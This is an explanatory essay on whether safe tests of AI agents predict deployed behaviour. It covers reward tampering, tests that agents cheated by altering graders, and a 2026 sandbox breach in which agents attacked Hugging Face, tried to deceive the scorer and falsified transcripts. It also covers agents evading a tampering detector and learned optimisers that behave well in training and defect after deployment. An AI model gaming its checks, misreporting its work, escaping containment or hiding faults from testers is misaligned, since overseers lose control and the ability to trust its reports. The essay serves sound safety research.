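The firm can measure part of the effect by giving the agent a random tenth of its suppliers and leaving the rest to the clerks. The clerks' results then stand in for a market without it, provided that suppliers don't tell each other what they learn about the agent. But the test only shows how suppliers respond to an agent that does a tenth of the buying, and fraudsters may not find it worthwhile to study the agent until it does all the buying.

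## What if the agent can affect its own test?

The purchasing agent can change its suppliers' behaviour, and it may also be able to change its own score. Suppose the firm's scoring program counts an order as harmful if a complaint about it is still in the inbox at the end of the day. The agent answers messages as part of its job and archives the ones it has answered. If 2% of its orders are harmful and it archives the complaints about 95% of those, the program will count only one order in 1,000 as harmful. A run of 1,000 orders then has a 37% chance of showing no harmful orders. If that happens, the firm would calculate its usual upper limit of 0.3%, although the true rate is almost seven times as high.

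### The assumption of a secure score

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that standard reinforcement learning assumes secure feedback, meaning that the agent's actions cannot alter the channel that delivers its reward, so the reward it observes always matches the reward it earned. Alexei, who plays his video game from outside, has this kind of score. Emmy's score is an entry in a file or an opinion in somebody's head, and both are part of the world she acts on.

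Kumar and colleagues distinguish two uses of a reward: evaluation, which defines how well the agent did the task, and feedback, which the agent learns from. In a simulation, a researcher can calculate the evaluation from data the agent can't affect. Once the purchasing agent is live, the firm can evaluate it only from inboxes, ledgers and colleagues' impressions, which the agent may be able to affect.

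The assumption is often reasonable. For example, a robot may work in a closed area while the computer that calculates its reward is elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to become more likely when agents are more capable, when single actions achieve more, and when the feedback passes through things the agent has to handle to do its job. The complaints inbox is one such thing. The researchers admit that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. The firm may never know why its agent archived the complaints, but the effect on the agent's score is the same in either case.

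### The reward button

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI, the ideal learner that maximises its total reward, to explain the incentive to tamper. Its programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI can get reward by working out what they want, but it can get more by taking control of the button. Researchers call this wireheading. The programmers could build the button into the agent as a sealed box that punishes attempts to open it, but an agent that understood this arrangement would still have a reason to take over the box.

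Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in 2011, which he called an observation-utility maximiser. It judges the predicted outcome of each plan by the utility function it has now, instead of by the signal it would receive later:

$$\text{signal maximiser: } \arg\max_p E[\,r \mid p\,] \qquad\quad \text{Dewey's agent: } \arg\max_p E[\,U_{\text{now}}(\text{outcome}) \mid p\,]$$

Here *p* is a plan, *r* is the reward the agent will receive and *U*<sub>now</sub> is its present utility function. Suppose buying office supplies honestly would earn a rating of 8 out of 10, while seizing the rating system would earn a 10 but leave the office without supplies. The signal maximiser compares 8 with 10 and seizes the system. Dewey's agent compares 8 with the value it now gives to an office without supplies, say 0, and buys the supplies.

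Demski and Garrabrant note that the problem of the button then vanishes, but somebody still has to specify the utility function or a way of learning it. An agent that learns it from people might change what those people want. For example, giving them a drug that made them care only about taking more of it would make their preferences very easy to satisfy.

A tester also can't tell the two agents apart when the rating system is out of their reach, because they behave alike. In a simulated market with a secure rating, both do the purchasing and get a score of 8. They would differ only where they could tamper with the rating, and there the tester can't rely on it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a system might behave as intended throughout training while planning to take control after deployment.

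AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a trained system might not, because reward may shape its habits without becoming something it pursues. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular system tampers.

### Decoupled feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the same mathematical form for sensor faults, hijacked reward channels and badly specified scores. Each state of the environment has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. In one example, a program trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

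Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can do well if the corruption can take any form. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every world has a mirror image in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. So the robot can't tell whether the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes is false. Because the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

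Limiting the corruption isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can always move wherever it likes. A Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward, and knows these limits, may still settle in one of the worst states. With 100 states of uncertain reliability, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 at each step.

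This happens because the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing contradicts a false high reward. Feedback is decoupled if the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another, such as when a supervisor assesses a situation the agent isn't in. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of them corrupts what it observes there.

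| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each pair lists the reward of state 1, then that of state 2. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, because most of those observations must then be right.

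The firm can use the same counting rule by comparing, for each order, the bank statement, the supplier's delivery record and the report of the colleague who opens the parcel. If the agent can falsify at most one of the three, the majority is correct. But if all three rely on a description that the agent wrote, one false description corrupts all three. Everitt and colleagues say their assumption suits faults that depend on where the agent is when it observes a reward, but it does not suit a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere.

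Everitt and colleagues also consider quantilisation, which makes the agent optimize less hard by having it choose at random from, say, the best-looking 1% of a trusted set of actions. Demski and Garrabrant note that if the average error over the whole set is below *c*, the expected overestimate for the chosen action is guaranteed to be at most 100*c*. Someone still has to find a trusted set and estimate its average error.

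### REALab: a score made of blocks

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind built REALab, a simulator that let them remove the secure feedback assumption in experiments. An agent moves through three-dimensional rooms and collects apples. An ordinary simulator sends the agent its reward directly, but in REALab the agent receives its reward only as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones. The researchers judge the agent by its true reward, which they calculate from the simulator's data.

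*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to compare several kinds of learner. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The paper counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed by more than 10 from the value the feedback program wrote.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
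| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

In the first two rows, the agent with the secure reward collected apples, while the one that read its reward from the blocks mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The usual assumption can hide this difference. The secure agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental disturbance.

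In the approval method, a supervisor scores each action for its long-term consequences and the agent picks the action with the best score. This removes the incentive to travel to the blocks, but the agent still tampered when its route to the apples brought it near the blocks. Decoupled approval is the same except that the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

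Suppose the true approval is 1 for buying and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 100 to whatever score appears next. The agent takes each action half the time. With ordinary approval, buying scores 1 and tampering scores 100. With decoupled approval, half of all answers are 100 points too high, whichever action the agent asked about. Answers about buying therefore average 51 and answers about tampering average 50, so the agent learns to buy.

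The proof of this result requires tampering to raise all scores equally, so it fails if the agent can raise the scores of particular answers. The supervisor must also know which actions lead to good results. In the experiment, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the secure rewards. Most of the improvement in the table came from approval rather than decoupling, and Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect of approval alone probably depends on the task.

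The detector experiment is perhaps the most useful one for testers. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent that was penalized whenever the detector fired. This agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. A firm that repeatedly adjusts its purchasing agent until an audit program finds nothing could likewise end up with an agent that evades the audit.

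### Language models that cheat in tests

Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning to train language models for complex work such as programming. Tests of these models often let them write and run code or search the internet, and an automatic grader scores the results. NIST, the US standards institute, described in late 2025 how several evaluators had caught models cheating. METR, which tests AI systems, saw models change the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. Scale AI found models looking up test answers online. Blocking their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many such tests, reduced their performance by about 15%.

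A good buyer constantly looks things up, but live orders have no published answers, so a model that relied on such answers in the test would do worse in use. NIST therefore counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule and could not have known that intent. It treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue.

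Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating by making versions of common tests that no honest solution could pass. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. Because these tests were designed to invite cheating, the results don't show how often cheating distorts ordinary scores. The firm could run a similar test by asking the agent to order an item that no supplier sells within the budget. A success on that order would be evidence about the scorer, not the agent's skill.

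### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. To prevent harm, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Between July 11 and 13, agents running the two models compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

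Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and OpenAI's own report together show that many of the test's assumptions were false.

| What the test required | What happened |
| --- | --- |
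| The agents had no open access to the internet | Some reached it from July 8 |
| Each agent worked alone | About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Every task had a solution | Some were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had one of these |
| The transcripts showed what the agents did | Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those examined, all on a small scale |
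| Staff would stop a dangerous test | After an alert on June 27, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue |

OpenAI took a compromised service offline on July 5 and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity from the attack on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

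Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not built that check, and the agents could have passed without doing either. Much as in the reward button example, the agents put their effort into the score rather than the assigned task.

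The incident is weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the research model that carried out most of the work was never meant for release. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, studied mainly one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable. The incident is much stronger evidence about the test's boundary, because a single breach refutes the assumption that harm cannot leave the test.

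OpenAI (2026) announced in late July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. In August, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026), the company promised stricter network limits, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. OpenAI also wrote that keeping its safeguards ahead of the risks includes pacing capability development when needed. These plans don't show that the new boundary will hold. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment under current systems, and that researchers don't expect better security controls to be enough.

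Anthropic, like OpenAI, has reported incidents during evaluation. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) cites Anthropic's post about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and lists misconfigured network boundaries and inadequate monitoring among the failures that recent incidents revealed.

Lu recommends relaxing safeguards only inside an inner sandbox, while an outer boundary that the agents cannot modify stays in force. A separate verifier should check that the boundary works. Lu argues that checking the boundary can be easier than judging the agents' plans, because a rule that blocks internet access applies regardless of why an agent wants access. However, a successful check covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

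### Can a safe test resemble useful work?

Better security would protect outsiders during a test, but it would not make the test more like deployment, and it might make it less so. The argument has six steps:

1. The tester does not yet trust the system, which might do something seriously harmful.
2. The tester must therefore keep the possible harm below some acceptable limit.
3. To be useful, the deployed system must be able to take actions that could exceed this limit if they went wrong.
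4. Deployment therefore allows consequences that the test does not.
5. This difference can affect what the system does or how others respond to it.
6. A clean record in a safe test therefore does not, by itself, show that the system will behave well when serious harm is possible.

Suppose the firm limits each test order to $100 but will let the live agent spend $20,000. Orders above $100 never appear in the test, so there is no overlap and the firm can't reweight its results to cover them. The fifth step holds here even if the agent never notices the limit. A fraudster won't spend a week forging an invoice for $100, but might for $20,000. An agent could also recognise the low limit as a sign that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

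The second and third steps are matters of degree, and the fifth is an empirical claim that is false for some systems. A program that only reads totals from scanned invoices gets the same image whether or not anyone will pay the bill, so the firm can test it safely on real invoices.

Realistic simulation is an attempt to extend this to agents. An agent can respond only to what it observes, so if a simulated order for $20,000 looks exactly like a real one throughout, the agent will treat both the same way, although only the real one puts money at risk. This is a good reply in principle, and it shows that the dilemma doesn't prove safe tests must fail. But the simulation has to remain convincing while the agent writes to suppliers, checks its balance and waits for parcels, and it has to include frauds that its designers might not think of.

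Realism can weaken containment as well. OpenAI gave some agents controlled access to web pages or software packages because their tasks required it. Each such tool makes a test more like real work, but it also adds a connection that the tester must secure. The firm also can't easily prove that its simulation is convincing. It could build two simulations, tell the agent that one is live and compare the results. A difference would be a warning, but matching results wouldn't show how the agent behaves when the danger is real, because both settings would be safe.

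Testing the agent on real tasks that can be reversed avoids the problem of imitation. The firm could let the agent buy from real suppliers while the bank holds every payment for 24 hours, so that a clerk can cancel mistakes. This would test the agent against real prices, messages and delays. But the clerk could not undo other harms, such as the agent telling a supplier the firm's maximum price or sending confidential files to a stranger. Lu makes the same point about shutting down a test, which may not undo the effect once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside the boundary. A task is also reversible only if the agent is confined to actions that the firm knows how to reverse, and the Hugging Face incident casts doubt on assuming that kind of confinement.

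The firm could instead keep the live agent under the same restrictions as in the test, with the $100 limit and the 24-hour hold. The third step then fails for this job, and the test record applies much more directly, although suppliers may still adapt. The drawback is that a clerk has to place every large order. The firm could raise the limit in stages, but each increase would let the agent do damage it had no opportunity to do before.

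## How much testing would rule out a failure that appears only in deployment?

Suppose the firm secures its scoring program, and the purchasing agent again completes 1,000 simulated orders without a harmful one. The agent could still have a fault that only live orders bring out. More simulated orders will reveal the fault only if its trigger sometimes occurs in the simulation, and the number needed depends on how rare the trigger is there. The testing needed also depends on which faults training tends to produce, since the firm needn't test for a fault that no trained agent has.

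### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training selects a system for its results on one set of examples, and a test usually checks its results on similar ones. If the simulated catalogue always lists the right supplier first, an agent that compares offers and an agent that always buys from the first supplier will place identical orders, and no number of tests with this catalogue can tell them apart. In a real catalogue, where suppliers pay for the top position, only the agent that compares offers is useful.

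D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind. In one of their examples, an epidemic, the number of infected people at first grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and *D* separately. Both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which they happened to start the fitting program.

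They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the task. In one study of skin lesions, doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous in ink, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. Any model with the best possible score on those photographs would have to use the ink, so training another model on them wouldn't help. When a process is underspecified, some of the models that pass the test may be good, but the test can't distinguish them from the others.

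To see how much this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated versions | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
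| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. For objects in unusual settings, the seed had little effect on how many images a copy got right but greatly changed which ones. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of these images, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

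Medical systems had a similar problem. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease, trained on images from four types of camera, differed more from one another in accuracy on a fifth type than on the standard test. The fifth type supplied only 287 test images, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the wider spread. They recommend stress tests, which check for specific behaviour the application requires. The firm could shuffle its catalogue, for example, but somebody would first have to suspect that the order of suppliers mattered.

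### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also do well in training by pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained on many different computer-generated levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored it. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

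To find out what the agent was pursuing instead, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Even that small advantage might come only from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

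Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. In a maze game, however, agents that had learned to find cheese in one corner still used the corner as a guide when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around it, until that region was quite large.

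A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent can learn the wrong goal even when a few training cases penalize it. The paper considers a mouse that should go to the cheese but may learn to go to the corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then averages at most 0.01 less than the best agent, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score could produce it. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes in deployment, and going to the corner in those mazes scores 0.8 less than going to the cheese, the agent averages 0.72 less than the best agent.

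The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep moving the cheese away from the corner. If the agent comes within 0.01 of the best result on this harder objective, it is also within 0.01 of the best score for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. In experiments, practical versions of the method made agents more robust, although some still pursued the wrong goal. The method also requires a simulator that can produce the levels that expose the wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them. For example, an adversary could shuffle the firm's catalogue but couldn't introduce a fraud that the simulator can't represent.

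### Learned optimisers

The CoinRun agent may have had only a habit of running right and jumping over things. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider what would happen if training produced a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, and if the system it produces is one too, they call that system a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

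Programmers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the learned optimiser's own objective, which only has to produce good results on the training examples. For instance, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may then navigate expertly to the furniture.

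Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour learned optimisers. In their simple model, training has a total effort *P* to spread over *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a system that can do an amount of search *x* for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of that effort. The total effort behind each decision is then

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000, and the ability to do 20 units of search uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, training without search puts 100 units into each, while training with search gives 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 5 + 20 = 25. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications. They also wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. Langosco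 and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisers either.

Learned optimisers are the reason Demski and Garrabrant worry about even small shifts. A new date format might make an ordinary program misread a few invoices, but a capable learned optimiser might exploit the difference for its own objective. It might even perform well in training only so that the developers keep it, while looking for signs that training has ended. (How well current models can recognise a test is a matter for measurement.)

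The developers could try to prevent this by repeatedly simulating the end of training, so that real deployment looks like another simulation. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would work well. Machine learning normally aims for good average performance, but this kind of error can come when it does the most damage. The developers also can't tell the system which moments matter most, because the plan relies on the system not knowing.

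### Waiting for a zero

Demski and Garrabrant use a much simpler problem to show how hard it is to trust a system just by watching it. A program prints a stream of digits. Printing 1 is fine, but printing 0 even once is a catastrophe. The tester can't understand the code and knows only that it is *L* bits long. How many 1s must the program print before the tester can be certain that it will never print 0?

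Some programs of that length never print 0, and others eventually do. To be certain that a program never will, the tester has to watch it for as long as the slowest of the failing programs takes to print 0. This waiting time, BB(*L*), is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given size can run before it stops. The function grows extremely fast. For the simplest Turing machines, the longest run that stops is 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 steps with five.

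No program can calculate BB(*L*) for every *L*, or even a number that is always at least as large. If one could, a tester could find out whether any given program would ever print 0 by running it for the calculated time and checking whether a 0 had appeared. But Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general procedure can do this, so BB(*L*) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

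Averaging over programs doesn't help. There are 2<sup>*L*</sup> programs of *L* bits, so even if all but the slowest output a 0 immediately, the average wait would be about BB(*L*)/2<sup>*L*</sup>. This also outgrows every computable function, because BB(*L*) grows too fast for dividing by 2<sup>*L*</sup> to cancel. Trusting only programs that compute quickly doesn't help either, because a few extra bits of code are enough to make a program wait much longer before its first 0.

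However, the average wait can be far longer than a tester's typical wait. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, and the slowest can make the average enormous, although a tester who picks one at random has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. The firm also doesn't need certainty about the entire future, because its reliability claim covers three months, or about 13,000 orders. The argument does show that no computable number of clean outputs is enough to trust every program of a given length. Demski and Garrabrant grant that short programs deserve more trust because they have less room for a hidden exception, but this reason for trust weakens very quickly as programs get longer.

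### A minimum error for random tests

Most testers will accept less than certainty. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate of the failure rate in deployment can be after a limited number of tests. In this analysis, the failure has a trigger, a condition that is rare in testing and more common in deployment. The trigger can be ordinary. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car was rarely tested in snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region.

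Let ε be the probability of the trigger in a test and δ its probability in use. *L* now stands for the loss gap, which is how much greater the average loss is with the trigger than without it. The tester runs *m* random tests and sees only the outputs. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the live loss, its expected error in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

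The proof compares two agents:

1. One agent never fails. The other behaves identically except when it meets the trigger. Their losses in use are 0 and δ*L*.
2. With probability (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, none of the tests contains the trigger. The two agents then produce the same record, so the tester must give the same estimate for both.
3. That estimate can't be close to both 0 and δ*L*. Its two errors add up to at least δ*L*, so on average it is wrong by at least δ*L*/2.

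Multiplying this average error by the probability in the second step gives (δ*L*/2)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. Srivastava's proof goes through a yes-or-no decision between the agents, which loses a factor of two, so his bound is correct but weaker than it could be.

Suppose the purchasing agent always places a harmful order when it meets the trigger and never otherwise, so *L* is 1. The trigger occurs in one simulated order in 10,000 and one live order in 20. After 1,000 tests, the minimum error is

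$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{4} \times 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points, 11 times the failure rate that the firm is willing to accept. The faulty agent has a 90% chance of a clean record, but in use it would place about ten harmful orders a day.

| Random test orders | Chance that none contains the trigger | Minimum error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.13 points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.46 points |
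| 30,000 | 5% | 0.06 points |

The firm needs about 30,000 simulated orders for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. With orders drawn from the real market, it would need only 59.

In practice the firm won't know ε or δ. It might be able to argue that no kind of order is more than 500 times as common in use as in testing, which is the ratio in the example. If the same order has the same outcome in both settings, the live failure rate is at most 500 times the test failure rate. To show that the live rate is at most one in 1,000, the firm would have to show that the test rate is at most one in 500,000. By the 3/*n* rule for a clean record, that takes about 1.5 million test orders without a failure. If some kinds of order occur in use but never in testing, the ratio has no limit, and no number of simulated orders would be enough.

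### Choosing the tests and looking inside

So far the firm has drawn its tests at random. A tester can also choose each one in the light of earlier answers, for example by trying variations on a message that seemed to confuse the agent. For this adaptive testing, Srivastava proves a minimum error of only

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1 - m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, this is about 0.002 percentage points, 500 times less than before. The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so each new order the tester tries has the same one-in-10,000 chance of containing it, however cleverly the tester chooses. But on average a trigger scattered this way is just as rare in use, where it would cause one harmful order in 10,000, well within the firm's limit. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that adaptive testing would miss a trigger that was common in use.

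Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in deployment but practically impossible for a tester to find. The deployment environment uses a secret key to produce inputs that the agent can recognise but that nobody without the key can produce in a reasonable time. A bank's digital signature works similarly. If an agent misbehaved only after seeing a validly signed payment confirmation, it would pass every test in which the firm had made up the confirmations. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester being unable to run the agent's recognition step separately. In the bank example, the firm could also trigger the misbehaviour by asking the bank to sign some test confirmations.

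Access to the system's internals could also help. Demski and Garrabrant note that their problem with the digits would be easy if the tester could examine the code. A tester who found an instruction to print 1 in an endless loop, for example, would know the answer immediately. The code of a neural network is much harder to read, but a tester may be able to build a probe, a program that examines the network's internal activity and predicts whether the network has detected the trigger. Suppose a probe catches 90% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 10% of other orders. If it fires on 14% of live orders, the firm can calculate that the trigger occurs in (14% − 10%) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 5% of them, even if no order has yet gone wrong.

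Somebody has to discover what the probe should look for and measure how often the probe makes mistakes. The calculation also requires a sample of live inputs, and a firm that had one could test the agent on it instead. Srivastava then estimates the live failure rate from the probe's results, but his correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't account for how often the probe fires. With the numbers above, his formula gives a failure rate of about −1.4% when the true rate is 5%.

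The paper is a preprint by a single author, so readers should check its proofs. The bound for random tests doesn't depend on the faulty correction, and the comparison of two agents confirms the bound. But the bound assumes that the faulty agent behaves exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent. A real fault might show some sign in ordinary orders, which would help the tester.

### Are trained networks worst-case programs?

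These results show that a hidden fault is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one. Srivastava acknowledges that he constructs worst cases and that typical trained models may not have such triggers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal agent can have the wrong goal, but they don't claim that training would produce such an agent. An engineer could reasonably reply that the purchasing agent is the product of training, not a program picked at random or designed to deceive its testers. Training has inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some rules instead of others that fit the examples equally well.

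One such bias is towards simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. A rule such as "buy carefully, except when the bank's signature is valid" needs an exception that brings no extra reward in training, so a bias towards simplicity should count against it. The CoinRun replication also supports the engineer. Agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of the level could have learned to collect coins there and ignore them elsewhere. That rule would have fit the training levels perfectly, but the agents learned to find coins everywhere.

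But the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. Running right is probably easier to learn than finding a coin, and buying from the first supplier is easier than comparing offers. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the choice came from the agent's own biases, which would have been wrong if the designers had wanted lines. A preference for simplicity may make elaborate hidden exceptions unlikely, but it may also make shortcuts more likely.

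To answer the argument, the engineer would need to estimate how often training produces a dangerous trigger. Suppose that a share *q* of training runs produces the faulty agent from the example and the rest produce agents that never fail. The average live failure rate over all runs is 5% of *q*, so keeping it below 0.1% requires *q* to be at most 2%. A clean record on 1,000 simulated orders hardly lowers the estimate of *q*, because the faulty agent also has a 90% chance of passing. The firm could instead train about 150 agents with different seeds and look for the trigger in each. If it found none, its 95% upper limit on *q* would be 2%. It would have to test the agents on orders like those in the real market, because 1,000 simulated orders would miss most of the faulty ones. Even if the average were low enough, a firm that bought a faulty agent would still face a 5% live failure rate.

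The 50 image classifiers are too few to support such a claim. Even if none of them had shown a given fault, the upper limit on its rate would be about 6%. The evidence would also have to come from systems trained in a similar way to the purchasing agent and about as capable. Small game-playing networks may have different biases, especially if more varied training does tend to produce learned optimisers. And if an attacker planted the trigger, studies of ordinary training would be of little use in estimating the risk, because the attacker could choose a trigger that the firm's tests were unlikely to contain.

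## How well do current evaluations predict behaviour in real use?

A developer can measure how well its tests predict live behaviour by making a forecast and later comparing it with what users encountered. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had each new model continue real conversations between users and an earlier model, and counted how often the new one misbehaved. The firm could similarly give a new purchasing agent the correspondence behind last month's orders, up to the point where someone had to make a decision, and record what the agent does next.

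### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The study covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before they answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model in ChatGPT, and keep the conversation leading up to each one.
2. Delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next reply.
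3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Have a separate model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

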